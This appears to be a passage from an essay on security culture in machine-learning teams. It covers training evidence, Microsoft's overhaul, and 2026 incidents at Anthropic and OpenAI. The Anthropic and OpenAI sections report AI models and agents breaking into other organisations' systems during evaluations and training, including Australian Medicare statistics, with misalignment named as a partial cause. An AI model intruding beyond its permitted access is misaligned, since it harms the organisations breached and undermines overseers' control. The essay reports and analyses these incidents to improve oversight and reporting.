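In a team without the eight practices, the product manager asks a developer to let the assistant edit the register, and the developer does so that afternoon because there is a demonstration on Friday. The data scientist assumes that the IT department approved it. The company's security specialist hears about it two days before the launch and objects, but the finance director has already announced the date and overrules her. In the second month, a clerk notices that a supplier's account has moved to an unfamiliar bank. She keeps quiet because the last colleague who raised a false alarm was reprimanded for holding up payments. By the time the real supplier complains, the company has paid £38,000 to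 a fraudster, and the clerk's manager asks why she didn't speak up.

In a team that follows these practices, the request goes to the owner of the supplier register, who puts it on the agenda of the next fortnightly review. The security engineer points out that granting it would disable the account check. The data scientist explains that the model can't reliably tell a genuine change request from a forged one. The clerk says that she currently telephones the supplier on the number already in the register. They agree that the assistant may fill in a form, but a clerk must make the call and enter the change. This saves four minutes per change, or four hours a month instead of the ten that finance hoped for. Building it takes an extra week, so the director postpones the launch.

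This team also makes mistakes. In the second month, a hurried clerk enters a change without phoning, realises the mistake at lunch and tells the register's owner. The payment tool holds payments until the next morning, so the owner can cancel the £38,000 payment. The team then changes the form to require the time of the call and the name of the person who answered. The team also warns colleagues who are building an assistant for travel expenses.

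The example is invented, so it can't prove that the practices work, but it does suggest how they might. Two technical controls protected the money. The assistant had no permission to edit the register, and the payment tool waited overnight. The team's habits kept the restriction in place when someone asked to remove it, and revealed the clerk's mistake before the payment went out.

### What do training, champions and workshops achieve?

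Organisations usually try to improve their security culture through training, but the best recent evidence on it is discouraging. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho and colleagues report a randomised trial in which they sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation over eight months. Some employees who fell for a message received one of several forms of training on the spot, and others received none. Trained employees failed later tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones, and most people spent very little time on the training page. Having recently completed the annual security course made no significant difference to failure rates.

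A difference of 1.7 points gives almost no protection when an attacker needs only one mistake. Suppose 12 per cent of untrained clerks would fall for a message, compared with 10.3 per cent of trained ones. If a fraudster sends it to 20 clerks, the chance that at least one falls for it is 92 per cent if they are untrained and 89 per cent if they are trained.

The result applies well to clerks who approve the assistant's payments, and fairly well to analysts who download models, because both are busy people making quick decisions about things that look normal. It applies less well to a design review, where several people have half an hour to discuss one question. The trial is therefore a reason to doubt short compulsory courses, but it provides little evidence about whether data scientists benefit from working with security staff.

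Some companies appoint security champions, members of ordinary teams who spend part of their time on security and keep in touch with the specialists. Becker, Parkin and Sasse analysed 608 survey responses from a large company for *Finding Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture* (2017) and found that attitudes to security rules varied greatly between its divisions. They concluded that champions should report their colleagues' problems to the people who write the rules, as well as passing the rules down. In an ML team, a champion might report that the approved version-control system can't handle the training file, so analysts keep copies on their laptops. The study did not measure whether champions reduce the number of vulnerabilities.

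Workshops have somewhat more direct support. Weir, Becker and Blair ran a short series with more than 80 developers in eight organisations. The teams' security practices improved even where no security specialist was available, and developers found better ways to persuade product managers to pay for security work. This matters for ML teams, whose members often say that their employers reward accuracy and speed. But the study compared the same teams before and after the workshops, without a control group, so some of the improvement may have come from the attention the teams received. The workshops also covered ordinary software, and an ML version would need someone who can explain poisoning and evasion.

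### Microsoft's overhaul

In 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that investigated major incidents for the US government, called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and said it needed an overhaul. The board was reporting on a breach in the summer of 2023, when hackers linked to China used an old signing key, which Microsoft should have retired, to forge credentials and read the email of senior American officials. The board blamed a series of avoidable errors.

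The Board based this judgement on Microsoft's conduct. The company had failed to detect the intrusion itself, and a customer, the State Department, noticed it first. It lacked controls that other cloud providers had. It had also published an explanation of how the hackers got the key, then left it uncorrected for months after learning that it was probably wrong.

Microsoft responded by expanding its Secure Future Initiative, which it had begun in November 2023. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. The company also tied part of its senior executives' pay to security goals. In September 2024 it said that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on the initiative.

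These figures come from Microsoft itself and measure effort. The Board can't return to check the results, because the government dismissed its members in January 2025. That July, attackers broke into many organisations' SharePoint servers through flaws that Microsoft's first patches had not fully closed. Microsoft sells so many products that one failure doesn't prove the overhaul failed, but it is a reason not to treat the figure of 34,000 engineers as proof of success.

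The technical lessons apply only partly to ML, because a signing key is not an ML component, but the Board's way of judging culture applies more fully. An investigator could ask any ML team who noticed its last incident, whether the assets involved had an owner, and how quickly the team corrected its first explanation.

### Anthropic moves its engineers

Anthropic has described in unusual detail what it did when it decided that its defences were falling behind. In early April 2026, about three months before it discovered that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, its security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features.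 Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

The engineers reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data. They set the computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and made internal services check one another's identity. After the July discoveries, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by 31 August, though some environments still needed a manual review.

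A speech about security can't replace a decision that requires sacrifice, such as taking 150 engineers off products. Exit criteria are also better than a fixed end date, because a team can't meet them just by waiting. But leaders can commit many people to security and still overlook where the next failure will happen. Anthropic admits that its effort missed evaluations, especially those run by other organisations, which is where its models got out.

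This is all the company's own account, and outsiders have been more critical. The Office of Rep. Casar objected that nothing in Anthropic's reply to its questions suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi calls the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. He also relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress in writing that the incidents were caused by misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later backed away from that explanation. The post of 31 August blames both operational security and the models' alignment.

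Independent reviews could separate claims from facts, depending on how much the reviewers can see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators also had extensive private data. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought these models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A second assessment is useful because a company has an interest in how it interprets its own warning signs.

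METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Redactions limited the detail METR could publish. If the number of changes to a system also doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, reviewers can give each change only half as much attention. A security budget therefore has to grow with the amount of work to review, as Anthropic's backlog of unchecked training environments had already shown in the spring.

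Neither review audited security culture, but closer access may make such an audit possible. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. People with that access could find out how often managers overrule security objections, which no published report now includes.

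### OpenAI tells Australia late

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public statistics belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August, while reviewing old training incidents, and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address. That was 84 days after the intrusion and between 10 and 40 days after the company found out. OpenAI says the agent saw no personal health records.

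Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and explained the delay. He said that the company wanted to understand more of the facts first (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*), and that staff had treated the matter as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*). Both habits are normal among engineers, because someone who reports a software bug is expected to describe it accurately and send it to the people who can fix it. But they are harmful when another organisation needs to know at once that somebody has been inside its systems.

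Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned to inform people even when it had only some of the facts. He also agreed that the breach might not have become known without the company's email. OpenAI deserves some credit for searching its records and reporting what it found, but the victim depended entirely on its willingness to do so.

The company says it now monitors models in real time during training, and that this let it warn New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. It is checking its agents' activity back to November 2025 and has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. The 48-hour claim is the most useful, because the state government can confirm or deny it.

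The Australian government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations in November, but did not release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The main public evidence for OpenAI's explanation of the delay is therefore still its own testimony. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages, reports delays and worries in Canberra as well.

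OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the inquiry that notifying the government had been voluntary. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that Australia will make it compulsory in a law planned for 2027, with a regulator to enforce it. The review had only recommended that the government "consider" compulsory reporting. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties. This protection applies the idea of reporting without blame to whole companies. It will work only if the deadline is clear, and the government has not yet set one.

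The invoice company can decide for itself, in an afternoon, how it will notify affected suppliers. It could name a person who must phone them within 48 hours, and write the first message in advance, with spaces for what the company knows, what it doesn't know yet and when it will call again.

### Does "culture" just mean blaming the staff?

Critics object that nobody can measure a culture, so investigators can blame a bad one for any breach without explaining what happened. Their evidence is often the breach itself. Managers can also use the word to avoid responsibility, because telling a clerk that she lacks a security mindset is easier than reducing the number of invoices she has to check.

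One reply is that an organisation should rely mainly on tools with safe defaults. A download program can refuse model files that can run code, a project template can start without an internet connection, and a retraining job can reject unsigned verdicts. None of these depends on anyone's mood or memory. Suppose a company starts 100 ML projects from a template that blocks outgoing traffic, and 5 per cent of teams switch the block off. Five projects are exposed, compared with 40 if the template allowed traffic and 60 per cent of teams remembered to block it. These percentages are invented, but the phishing trial suggests that a training course would be unlikely to close such a gap.

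But defaults cover only the problems somebody foresaw. OpenAI's staff could not have learned from a template whom to call in Canberra. People also have to build the defaults, fund them and refuse requests to remove them, such as the request to let the assistant edit the register. It seems right to fund defaults first, and to judge a culture partly by whether the defaults survive.

A company can avoid circular judgements by measuring behaviour before anything goes wrong. Useful measures include:

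- the time between learning of an incident and telling the people it affects
- the share of dismissed warnings that a second reviewer would reinstate
- the number of security objections that managers overruled, with their reasons
- the share of projects that still use the safe defaults after six months

It should publish these by team or department, because a league table of individual clerks would bring back the blame.

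Counts of reported faults are harder to interpret, since a rise can mean that there are more faults or that staff are more honest about them. Testers can help to separate the two by planting harmless faults in the company's systems, such as a flipped label or a password that opens nothing. Suppose they plant ten each year. In the first year, staff report 3 of the 10 planted faults and 12 real ones. If real faults are as easy to notice as planted ones, there were about 12 / 0.3 = 40 real faults. In the second year, staff report 6 of the 10 and 18 real ones, so the same method gives an estimate of about 18 / 0.6 = 30 real faults. Reports of real faults rose by half, while the estimated number of real faults fell by a quarter. These estimates are rough with only ten planted faults, and a larger company should plant more.

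A trial could test whether culture or defaults matter more. Researchers would randomly split ML teams into four equal groups. One group would get templates with safe defaults, another would get protected time and joint design reviews, a third would get both, and the fourth would get neither. Each team would build a system from a plan with ten planted weaknesses, and the researchers would count how many the team removed before release.

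Such a trial would have to be large. If teams without help remove 36 per cent of the weaknesses, researchers who want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 50 per cent would need about 190 weaknesses on each side of the comparison, assuming every result is independent. But results within a team tend to be similar, because some teams are more careful than others. With a moderate correlation of 0.2, the researchers would need about 540 weaknesses on each side, which means 54 teams per side and 108 in total. The invoice company could never run this alone, but a large technology company could, or an industry body with many members. If the templates accounted for nearly all the improvement, companies should spend less on reviews and campaigns. If teams with both did much better than teams with templates alone, the critics would have to accept that the habits matter too.
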